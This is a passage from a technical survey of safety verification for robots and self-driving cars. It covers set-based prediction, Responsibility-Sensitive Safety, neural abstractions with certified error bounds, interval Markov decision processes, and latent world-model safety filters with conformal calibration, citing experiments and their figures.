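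Lützow and colleagues give bounds of this statistical kind without assuming a particular distribution. In their experiments on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than simpler methods, with sets of similar or smaller size. A robot arm's errors are probably much more regular than pedestrians' behaviour.

Other researchers fit the prediction to each road user during the drive. In a simulation in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025), 89 per cent of 1,500 predicted regions contained the other vehicle's planned position. The rate fell from 100 per cent one step ahead to 77 per cent ten steps ahead, mainly because the method had not yet detected a change of manoeuvre. The paper argues that this is not critical, because new predictions replace the old ones before the later steps arrive. That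 argument is weaker for a Munich-type gate, which approves a plan because its fail-safe manoeuvre stays clear of the predicted regions until the car stops.

### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem in robots that move through crowds. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Worst-case prediction easily causes the same problem. A pedestrian who may walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds, so the predicted positions of a few people on both sides of a street are enough to block it.

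Stopping is not always safe either. *Don't double it* (2026) discusses cars that assume the most dangerous possible vehicle is behind every obstruction, such as an infinitely long one that emerges at top speed. In dense traffic, this assumption can cause deadlock, and it can make the car unpredictable enough to endanger others.

The Munich group's main response is to assume that people obey the law. The car can then use the two-lane road again, because oncoming cars are predicted to stay on their side. But the prediction is now sound only for law-abiding behaviour, so the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a collision. It may still be in one, and may injure a pedestrian who breaks a rule. Koschi and Althoff accept this because a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and because no car can prevent another from driving into it.

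Trautman and Krause proposed a different remedy. They attributed the problem to planners that model people's paths as independent of the robot's, when people in a crowd make room for one another. A robot that expects this cooperation can find a way through. But its safety then depends on strangers stepping aside, and a distracted person may not. A statistical model of how people usually adjust can make the robot more useful, but it is not an over-approximation of what they might do.

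Some forms of mutual influence can be modeled without losing soundness. Koschi and Althoff's *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* adds interaction to set-based prediction, which can exclude, for example, paths that pass through a stationary vehicle. Earlier observations can similarly narrow the predictions for hidden road users. If the car saw an empty side street a second ago, anyone there now can have traveled only a limited distance into it. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses such observations to shrink the worst-case regions while keeping the guarantee. The rule that others must leave a safe distance when they merge is a stronger assumption, because drivers can break it. In the Munich test drives, this rule left the car enough free space on roads with several lanes.

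### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is a set of formulas for safe distances, such as the gap in the two-car example, and for what a car must do when a distance becomes too short. It needs less calculation because it does not compute every region that other road users could occupy. It is also designed to avoid defensive driving that would block traffic.

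*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof, made with a theorem prover, that cars following the RSS rules do not collide in the direction of travel. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), the guarantees require all road users to comply with RSS. Pek and colleagues object that a car can respond exactly as RSS prescribes and still cause an accident, because the common-sense assumptions of RSS leave out some legal behaviours of other drivers. Their own gate covers those behaviours, but it needs a detailed map and a new search for an escape in every cycle, which took 177 milliseconds on average.

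## Learned dynamics with certified error bounds

The Munich group chose its limits on braking and walking speed by hand, then checked them against recordings. A more direct way to make a learned model over-approximate is to fit it, prove a limit on its error, and treat every outcome within that limit as possible. Suppose a network predicts that each pumping step adds 6.5 litres to the tank. If its error never exceeds 1.5 litres, the inflow lies between 5 and 8 litres, the same range the handwritten model assumed. The widened forecast is a sound abstraction if the error limit holds in every state, not only in the tested ones.

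### Neural abstractions

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, did this for systems with known equations that are difficult to analyse. Write f(x) for the rate at which the system changes in state x, and N(x) for a network's approximation of that rate. The network is a neural abstraction with error bound ε if, for every x in the region of interest,

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε.

The abstract system changes at the rate N(x) + d, where d is any time-varying disturbance of size at most ε. Along any real path, f(x) − N(x) is such a disturbance, so every real path is also a path of the abstract system. A proof that the abstract system is safe therefore also applies to the real system.

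To find such a network, a program first trains a network on a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole continuous region, not just the sample, for a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, the program adds that state and some nearby states to the training data and trains the network again. This process repeats until the solver proves that no such state exists.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and grows at the rate x², and we want an error of at most 0.1. A network trained only on the states 0 and 1 may learn N(x) = x, which is exactly right at both. The solver then returns x = 0.5, where the network gives 0.5 and the true rate is 0.25. After training on that point too, the network may learn

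N(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5).

This is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1, and its largest error in between is 0.0625, so the solver finds no further counterexample.

The second term is a ReLU neuron, like those in the ACAS Xu networks. It divides the range at 0.5, and the network's graph is a straight line on each side. Training therefore also determines how the state space is divided into regions with simple motion, and SpaceEx, an existing tool for linear systems, can compute the reachable set.

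Abate and colleagues proved safety on all six of their benchmarks, which had one to three variables. The established tool Flow*, which works on the equations directly, was faster on a jet engine model (1.3 seconds against 215) and a steam governor (62 seconds against 219), but failed on the other four. In two of those four, the rate of change can become infinitely steep, and Flow* relies on derivatives. The networks had at most 28 neurons because the solver slows down sharply on larger ones and SpaceEx performs poorly with many regions.

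In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) removed much of the first obstacle. They divide the state space into boxes and replace the equations in each box with a linear formula and a proven error bound. A network verifier can then do the check, and the program splits any box where the formula is too crude. They certified ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons. One of these, for a spacecraft with seven variables, took 95 seconds. The older solver timed out after an hour on eight of the ten.

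They also tested a network that predicts the next 50 states of a system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the verifier found 29 counterexamples where a prediction was off by more than 0.1 and certified the other 99.03 per cent of the region. A gate could use the model's predictions in the certified part and block any action that leads outside it.

All these certificates compare a network with equations rather than with the physical system, so they would not reveal a worn valve that the equations leave out. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues compared two networks instead. They trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on recorded paths of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and then trained a second network, 98.4 per cent smaller, to imitate it. After 89 hours, the verifier had certified that the small network stays within 0.6 of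 the large one. The certificate does not show how well the large network predicts the Lorenz system.

### Planning with ranges of probabilities

Accurate equations are often unavailable or too complex to use, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). Random disturbances such as wind are also a problem, because a bound that covers every conceivable gust may be too wide to permit any flight. Researchers therefore often bound probabilities instead.

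A Markov decision process lists, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. An interval Markov decision process gives only a range for each of these probabilities. Guarantees derived from this model hold for the real system if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed their shield from a model of this kind.

The planner assumes that an adversary picks the probabilities after seeing the chosen action. Write Vₖ(s) for the chance of success that the planner can guarantee from state s with k steps left. Then

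Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′)·Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and p can be any set of probabilities that fits the ranges for s and a and adds up to 1. The adversary's best choice is easy to compute. Give every next state the lower end of its range, then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst state.

| Next state | Range | Chance of success from there | Adversary's choice |
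|---|---|---|---|
| near the goal | 0.60–0.80 | 90% | 0.60 |
| delayed | 0.10–0.30 | 50% | 0.20 |
| crashed | 0.05–0.20 | 0% | 0.20 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, 0.15 goes to the crash, bringing it to its upper limit, and 0.10 goes to the delay. The guaranteed chance of success is 64 per cent.

A small uncertainty in the probability of failure at each step can grow over many steps. If a machine fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 at each step, its risk of failing within ten steps is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, and at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1 per cent. The midpoint, 0.03, would give 26.3 per cent. A gate with a risk limit of 30 per cent would allow the ten steps if it used the midpoint, but refuse them if it used the upper bound.

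The adversary can usually pick a different probability each time the same situation comes up, as in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025). This doesn't affect the failing machine, because 0.05 is the worst choice every time. It does affect a plan that needs a coin to land heads and then tails, when the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If both tosses use the same coin, the plan has at least a 24 per cent chance of success. An adversary who can swap coins between the tosses can reduce this to 16 per cent. If the coin in fact stays the same, the 16 per cent guarantee is sound but lower than it needs to be.

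Worst-case planning also favours the machines that developers have measured most. The planner would choose a machine with a failure rate between 0.02 and 0.03 per step over the one above, because its worst-case chance of failure over ten steps is lower, at 26.3 per cent. It would do so even if the other machine's true failure rate were 0.01.

### Ranges from samples of the noise

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, obtained such ranges for a drone in turbulence. They knew the drone's linear equations of motion but not the distribution of the gusts.

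The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions. Each action aims for the centre of one region, and the model offers it only in regions where the drone could reach that target exactly from any starting point if there were no wind. With wind, the drone ends up at the target plus the effect of a gust, so the same sample of gusts can be used for every action. The program shifts the sample to the target, counts how many points fall in each region, and turns each count into a range of probabilities.

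A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how wide the ranges have to be. With N samples, the true probability lies within

√(ln(2/β) / 2N)

of the observed share, except with probability β. All the ranges have to be right at once. In a second task, in which a satellite had to dock with another one, there were about 6.4 million different ranges, so an overall confidence of 95 per cent required β to be about 8 in a billion. With 3,200 samples, the formula then gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points. A single range at 95 per cent confidence would have a margin of 2.4 points, so the millions of extra ranges cost surprisingly little. Precision is more expensive, because halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Badings and colleagues used a different formula that is much tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1.

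For the drone, they used 25,515 regions. With 3,200 samples, they could guarantee at least a 75 per cent chance of reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle. They also built a model that treated the observed shares as exact probabilities. It overestimated the drone's success rate in simulation, while the model with probability ranges never did. The satellite task needed 158,125 regions, and the guaranteed chance of success was 56 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in simulation.

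Badings and colleagues assume that the gusts always come from the same distribution, which they concede may be questionable in practice. The controller also has to observe the drone's exact position and speed, and the engineers have to know its mass and friction exactly.

Another weakness is that the method assigns zero probability to landing in any region where no sample falls. The shields that sample futures from a learned model have the same gap.

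### When the equations are unknown too

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that closes this gap and needs no equations. It requires a simulator that can start from any state, and a Lipschitz constant L. The constant means that, under the same noise, two starting states a distance r apart lead to states at most L·r apart.

The constant L makes it possible to bound the landing points for a whole cell of the state space from one sample. Suppose a cell is 2 centimetres wide, L is 1.5, and the simulator starts at the centre. Any other start in the cell is within 1 centimetre of the centre, so it would land within 1.5 centimetres of the sampled landing point. DARSY draws a ball of that radius around each landing point. Balls that lie entirely inside another cell count towards the lower end of that cell's range, and balls that touch it count towards the upper end.

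A first batch of samples determines which cells are plausible destinations. A second batch gives the probability ranges for those cells and an upper limit on the probability of landing anywhere else. That limit is above zero even if no sample landed outside those cells. The planner counts landing outside them as failure.

This allowance for unseen outcomes is much of the reason the tool needs so much data. In a benchmark where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, DARSY used about 250,000 cells and an overall confidence of 99.9 per cent. At that confidence, an outcome that never appears in M samples can still have a probability of about 25/M. The third column of the table shows what remains of a guarantee if this allowance applies at every step of a 100-step plan.

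| Samples per cell and action | Allowance per step | Left after 100 steps | DARSY's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 8% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 78% | 77.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.025% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

The car reached the top in all 1,000 simulated runs at every sample size. A gate requiring a guaranteed 90 per cent chance of success would still have rejected the plan in the first two cases, only because there was too little data. The result in the last row required about 75 billion simulated steps, more than any real car could supply, and a guarantee from a simulator applies to the real car only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

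The Lipschitz constant must also come from outside the data. Badings and colleagues suggest getting it from expert knowledge or worst-case reasoning about a family of models, and say that estimating it from observations alone requires further assumptions about smoothness. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise assumes a known bound for nonlinear systems. Some such assumption is unavoidable because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump between neighbouring points. Collisions and slipping wheels cause changes close to jumps, and a gate matters most in those situations.

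### Ranges from a neural network

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) starts from an already trained model, which adds noise with a known Gaussian distribution to a neural network's prediction of the next state. For each cell, the program bounds the network's predictions with linear relaxation, the technique that verifiers use on the ACAS Xu controllers. Within these bounds, the probability of landing in another cell is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to that cell's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible. These two values are the ends of the probability range for that transition.

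This stage involves no sampling, so the ranges hold with certainty, but only for the network plus its noise. Adams and colleagues treat that combination as the system itself. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to analysing the kind of world model that a gate would use. To cover the real system too, developers could widen the predictions by an error bound, as in a neural abstraction, but they would again need equations or an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant to get that bound.

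The program begins with a coarse grid and splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. On a three-variable task in which a car had to overtake an obstacle, it finished with about 10,000 cells after 36 minutes. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest of those cells would have needed about five times as many. A five-variable task, using networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, took 15,000 cells and two hours.

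### The number of states

DARSY's temperature-control benchmarks use a grid with 12 cells per variable, which gives 12² cells for two variables and 12³ for three, plus one state for everything outside the grid. The building times are for 100,000 samples per cell and action.

| Variables | States | Transitions | Time to build (seconds) | Guarantee with 1,000 samples | Guarantee with 100,000 samples |
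|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 21,300 | 2.4 | 76.8% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 1,729 | 3 million | 44 | 71.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 20,737 | 430 million | 1,381 | 61.7% | 99.5% |

Ten variables would need 62 billion cells. Larger cells reduce this number, but they also enlarge the balls around the samples and force the model to treat more different states alike. Smaller cells create more ranges, each of which needs its own share of the permitted error. They also cause more balls to straddle a boundary between cells, where they raise the upper ends of several ranges without raising any lower end. DARSY can partly offset this by adding ranges for blocks of neighbouring cells, since a ball that straddles two cells may still lie within one block. On a task with a single temperature, this raised the guarantee from zero to 73.8 per cent with the same number of samples.

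*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of ranges by estimating each variable separately. With four variables and 12 cells each, an action can lead to 20,736 cells, but separate tables need only 4 × 12 = 48 ranges. On the paper's benchmarks, this raised the guaranteed chance of success by up to 25 percentage points and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23, though the planner still has to work through every cell. The method requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others. A gust that changes a drone's position and speed together breaks this condition, although a change of coordinates sometimes restores it.

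Data from ordinary operation would also cover the cells unevenly, as with the delivery robot that had trained mainly in one corridor. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* observes that estimates of a learned abstraction's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, and that an agent breaks this assumption as its policy changes. The paper proposes updating the error bounds during operation and using them to set how far ahead the agent may plan. It gives no algorithm for this, and the new bounds would need enough data from each place the agent plans to go.

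These grids cannot be used on camera images, because even a tiny greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables. A robot that learns from images therefore has to plan in a compressed internal state, for which nobody has equations or an obvious Lipschitz constant.

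## Safety filters inside a robot's learned world model

In a robot's latent world model, an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, that serves as the robot's internal state. A second network predicts the next vector from the current one and the robot's action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter built on such a model to prevent failures like spilling sweets from an open bag. Writing equations for how sweets move inside a soft bag would be extremely difficult, but anyone can tell from a picture whether they are on the table.

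### From images to a safety value

The filter needs an encoder that turns an image into a latent vector z, a prediction f(z, a) of the next vector given the robot's action a, and a failure classifier ℓ(z), which is negative if the vector comes from a picture of a failure and positive otherwise. In the simplest experiment, the encoder reduced a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, to a vector of 544 numbers. The encoder was trained to produce vectors from which a decoder could reconstruct the image. The training recordings have to include some failures.

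The classifier recognises a spill only after it has happened. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the earlier states from which failure is unavoidable. It gives each state a safety value V, which is the lowest ℓ the robot will encounter from there on if it always acts as safely as possible. The value satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

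V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}.

A simplified bag of sweets shows how this works.

| State of the bag | ℓ | Possible next states | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright | 2 | upright, tilted | 2 |
| tilted | 1 | upright, sweets sliding | 1 |
| sweets sliding | 0.5 | spilled | −1 |
| spilled | −1 | spilled | −1 |

While the sweets are sliding, nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is positive, but V is already negative because every action leads to a spill. The states where V is not negative correspond to the set W that a shield computes.

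Before each action, the filter predicts the next vector and checks its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy takes the action that leads to the highest value. For example, if the robot tries to pull a tilted bag further over, the filter predicts "sweets sliding", and the backup policy turns the bag upright.

No computer can tabulate V for every vector of 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore estimated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which requires no further accidents in the real world. The learner starts from the encoding of a recorded image, follows the model's predictions for a limited number of steps (25 in the car experiment), and adjusts its estimate of V to fit the Bellman equation.

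The resulting filter is not sound, even relative to its own world model, because reinforcement learning only approximates V, with no bound on the error. The Bellman equation also becomes less strict when the model predicts several possible next vectors, because it uses their average value. If one outcome in a hundred has value −1 and the rest have value 1, the average is 0.98, whereas a shield would use the worst value, −1. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and the value can all contain errors.

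### A car, some blocks and a bag of Skittles

These errors can be measured for a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, because the exact value can be computed on a grid. The image-based filter classified about 1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and about 3 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. A filter trained the same way on the car's exact position missed 5 per cent of the unsafe states, so reinforcement learning alone can introduce errors of this size. The image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact controller stays safe.

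Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on data without any right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe when turning right was the only way to save the car. The filter therefore becomes more conservative when the model hasn't learned all of the robot's options. Later experiments showed that it is more dangerous for the model to have gaps in what it has learned about hazards.

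In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives results for 50 runs with each method. The alternative filter estimates each action's risk of failure and rejects the action if that risk is above a limit.

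| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The team then tested the filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs whether or not the filter was on, so the filter did not seem to impair it.

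The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the model mispredicted how they would move.

### Predictions outside the training data

A gap in the training data can hide a hazard, like the forklifts that the delivery robot had never encountered. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. When they asked the model to predict a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the map, so a filter that relied on this prediction would allow the drive.

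Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar steps as failures. They train several networks to predict the next vector from the same recordings. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. A score u measures the disagreement, leaving out the randomness that every network predicts. The classifier in the Bellman equation then becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a scaling factor. Whenever u exceeds the threshold ε, this is negative, so the backup policy steers away from unfamiliar situations as it does from known failures.

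The score has to cover both the current vector and the action, because the predicted vector alone can look ordinary, as with the car that jumped to safety. In a test with no failures in the training data, a filter using the disagreement score identified 95 per cent of the unsafe states, while one that checked only whether the vector looked familiar identified 56 per cent.

Seo and colleagues use held-out recordings to set the threshold ε so that the score stays below it for most steps of most familiar trajectories. This gives a statistical guarantee against false alarms on familiar data, but no bound on how many unfamiliar steps go unnoticed. When ε was raised by 0.3, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 95 to 43 per cent.

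In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the earlier latent filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The new filter overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the earlier one, but the robot completed the task in 72 per cent of runs with the new filter and 68 per cent with the earlier one.

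Networks with the same training data can also agree on the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery area and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score barely changed, and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. Write ẑ for the predicted next vector and q for a radius based on recent errors. The filter replaces V(ẑ) with

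min V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ.

Like the certified error bounds in the previous section, this method widens the forecast and uses its worst case, but q comes from recent errors instead of a proof. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, which raised q, and the filter steered the car away in time.

To choose q, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference. The method aims for a target share α of errors larger than q, and adjusts a working level αₜ after every step:

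αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than q and 0 otherwise. The next q is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors, so a miss makes the filter more cautious. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ), however the world changes. With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps.

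Very large values of q would include vectors that match no physical state, so Cao and Bansal cap it. They set the cap from earlier recordings, so the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those recordings. For their real robot, the theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 75 per cent that the fraction of steps in which errors exceed the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/T. This bound allows many misses, and a miss may come when it is most dangerous. The theorem covers prediction errors but not errors in V.

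The filter did better in practice than this bound suggests. In one test, a real robot used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and Cao and Bansal replayed throws that had originally missed. When they fed the world model outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many of these throws as the next best filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot. Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee. Its radius can grow only after an error has appeared, which is too late if the first error causes a failure.

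### What the encoder leaves out

A filter can fail even when every prediction is accurate, because the encoder may give a safe state and an unsafe one the same vector. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. It lifted it in time in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with only the colour camera.

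In a simulated version, a vehicle overheats in a hot zone, but the burn shows in the colour image only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without any image showing the failure.

Classification accuracy understated the problem with the wax. A simple classifier that read the colour encoder's vector labelled 87 per cent of the states correctly, but Kim and colleagues estimated that the vector removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 per cent for the infrared vector. As a partial remedy that needs no infrared camera in operation, they trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting helps but still could not measure the temperature, so it often lifted the pan earlier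 than necessary.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that some encoders discard too much information for any safety filter to compensate. They illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole on a track. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Without friction, these two quantities and the motor's force determine how the pole moves, so the latent model can be exact. Two simulated runs with the same starting angle produced identical latent vectors and commands, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. A monitor that reads only the vectors and commands cannot distinguish the runs, and the prediction error is zero in both.

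### Margins that would restore a certificate

A certificate is still possible if the hidden part of the state can do only limited damage. Write h(x) for the true safety of a physical state x, where negative means unsafe, and φ(z) for the safety that the filter calculates from the vector. The states that share a vector form its fiber. Pick one reference state on each fiber and make sure that φ never overstates its safety. The fiber defect D is the furthest that safety can drop below the reference anywhere on a fiber the system can reach. Then

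h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D.

Suppose h = 0.5 − 0.5y and the encoder drops y. With y = 0 as the reference, the filter always calculates 0.5. If y never exceeds 0.8, D is 0.4 and the true safety is at least 0.1. If y can reach 1.2, the true safety can fall to −0.1 while the filter still calculates 0.5. If y can grow without limit, no margin is large enough.

Errors in the latent model require another margin. Suppose the predicted rate of change of z is off by at most γ, φ changes by at most L per unit of z, and the filter lets φ fall no faster than r times its current value. Model errors can then push φ below the filter's boundary by at most σ = Lγ/r. If the filter enforces a boundary of σ + D instead of zero, φ stays above D and the physical system stays safe. The designers still have to check that the filter can enforce the stricter boundary.

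Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for 60 learned encoders of the cart and pole. They trained all 60 in the usual way, but also trained half to retain the cart's position in the encoding. On their safety scale, a cart at the centre of the track scores 1.

| Training | Typical model-error margin | Typical fiber defect | Encoders with room left after both margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 of 29 |
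| Also keeps cart position | 0.35 | 0.03 | 29 of 30 |

They excluded one ordinary encoder because its cart left the track. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have preferred the ordinary encoders. The estimates come from samples and require the true physical state, so a developer can use them to choose an encoder but not to certify one.

### Conformal calibration

Developers rarely have the true state, but they can record which actions ended badly. Conformal calibration uses these records to limit how often a filter misses a hazard. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. A camera can show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle is full before the robot pours. The camera-only model predicted a risk below 20 per cent for more than half of the action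 sequences that caused a spill.

The researchers recorded 50 spills and the risk that the model had predicted before each one. They wanted the filter to miss at most 12 per cent of spills, so they set it to refuse any action whose predicted risk was at least as high as the sixth-lowest of these 50 predictions. A new spill's predicted risk is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with those 50, so the chance that it falls below the sixth-lowest is at most 6/51, or 11.8 per cent.

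This argument assumes that the old spills and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 51 spills is equally likely. It fails if, for example, the robot switches to a heavier bottle or a policy that pours differently.

The bound holds even for a poor model, but a poor model has to refuse more. The table shows results for each model from 50 runs with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

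| Sensors | Refuses at a predicted risk of | Full bottle spilled | Empty bottle poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 60% |

Both filters missed about as many spills as planned. Because pouring from an empty bottle is safe, the filter using only the camera had a conservatism of 82 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the filter with the touch sensor.

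The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures to limit misses to a share δ, so a limit of one in a million requires 999,999. The limit applies to each hazard separately, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of hazards, as it did with repeated fillings of the tank.

### The overlap of safe and unsafe actions

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) ask how many refusals a given encoder makes unavoidable. They group recorded steps with similar vectors and similar actions into cells. A step is a hazard if a failure occurs during it or if the backup policy can no longer prevent one afterward. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazard.

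| Cell | Safe steps | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Here the overlap is 60 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B and C to catch every recorded hazard, so it also refuses their 60 safe steps. Refusing only B and C is enough, so 60 per cent is the lowest possible conservatism for such a filter on these data. The general proof is the same, because the filter must refuse every cell with a recorded hazard, including the safe steps in it.

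The overlap depends on cell size. With very small cells, each step would be alone in its cell and the overlap would be zero. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so its conservatism may be lower than the overlap. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size.

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A block appeared at a random position and was visible only in the camera image, while the encoders received the ball's own position and speed directly. A hazard was any action that made the ball touch a wall or the block, either at once or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs. In the first, the filter reads the same vector as the planner, and the encoder is trained without safety labels. In the second, the filter reads a vector from a world model trained jointly on prediction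 and safety labels. In the third, the filter has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to miss at most 2 per cent of hazards.

| Encoder | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Trained jointly with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
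| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts still, but they stopped the planner from reaching most goals.

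The planner's own encoder kept almost no information about the block. The two filters were tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the planner's encoder never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter using the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86 per cent of the pairs.

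The first filter still met its overall limit because it caught nearly all the other hazards, and the 2 per cent limit applies to the average over the mix of hazards in the recordings. In a maze with more blocks, exchangeability would fail and the miss rate would rise towards 15 per cent. Developers who check only the overall rate would not discover that the filter misses one kind of obstacle far more often than the others.

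The 2 per cent limit does not strictly apply to the runs with the planner either, because the calibration data came from random actions and a planner chooses its actions differently. In those runs, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, which refused 19 per cent of safe actions in the recordings instead of 16. The results cover one maze and one world model. Refusals also depend on more than the information available, since the same small classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position.

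### Probabilistic guarantees for a whole plan

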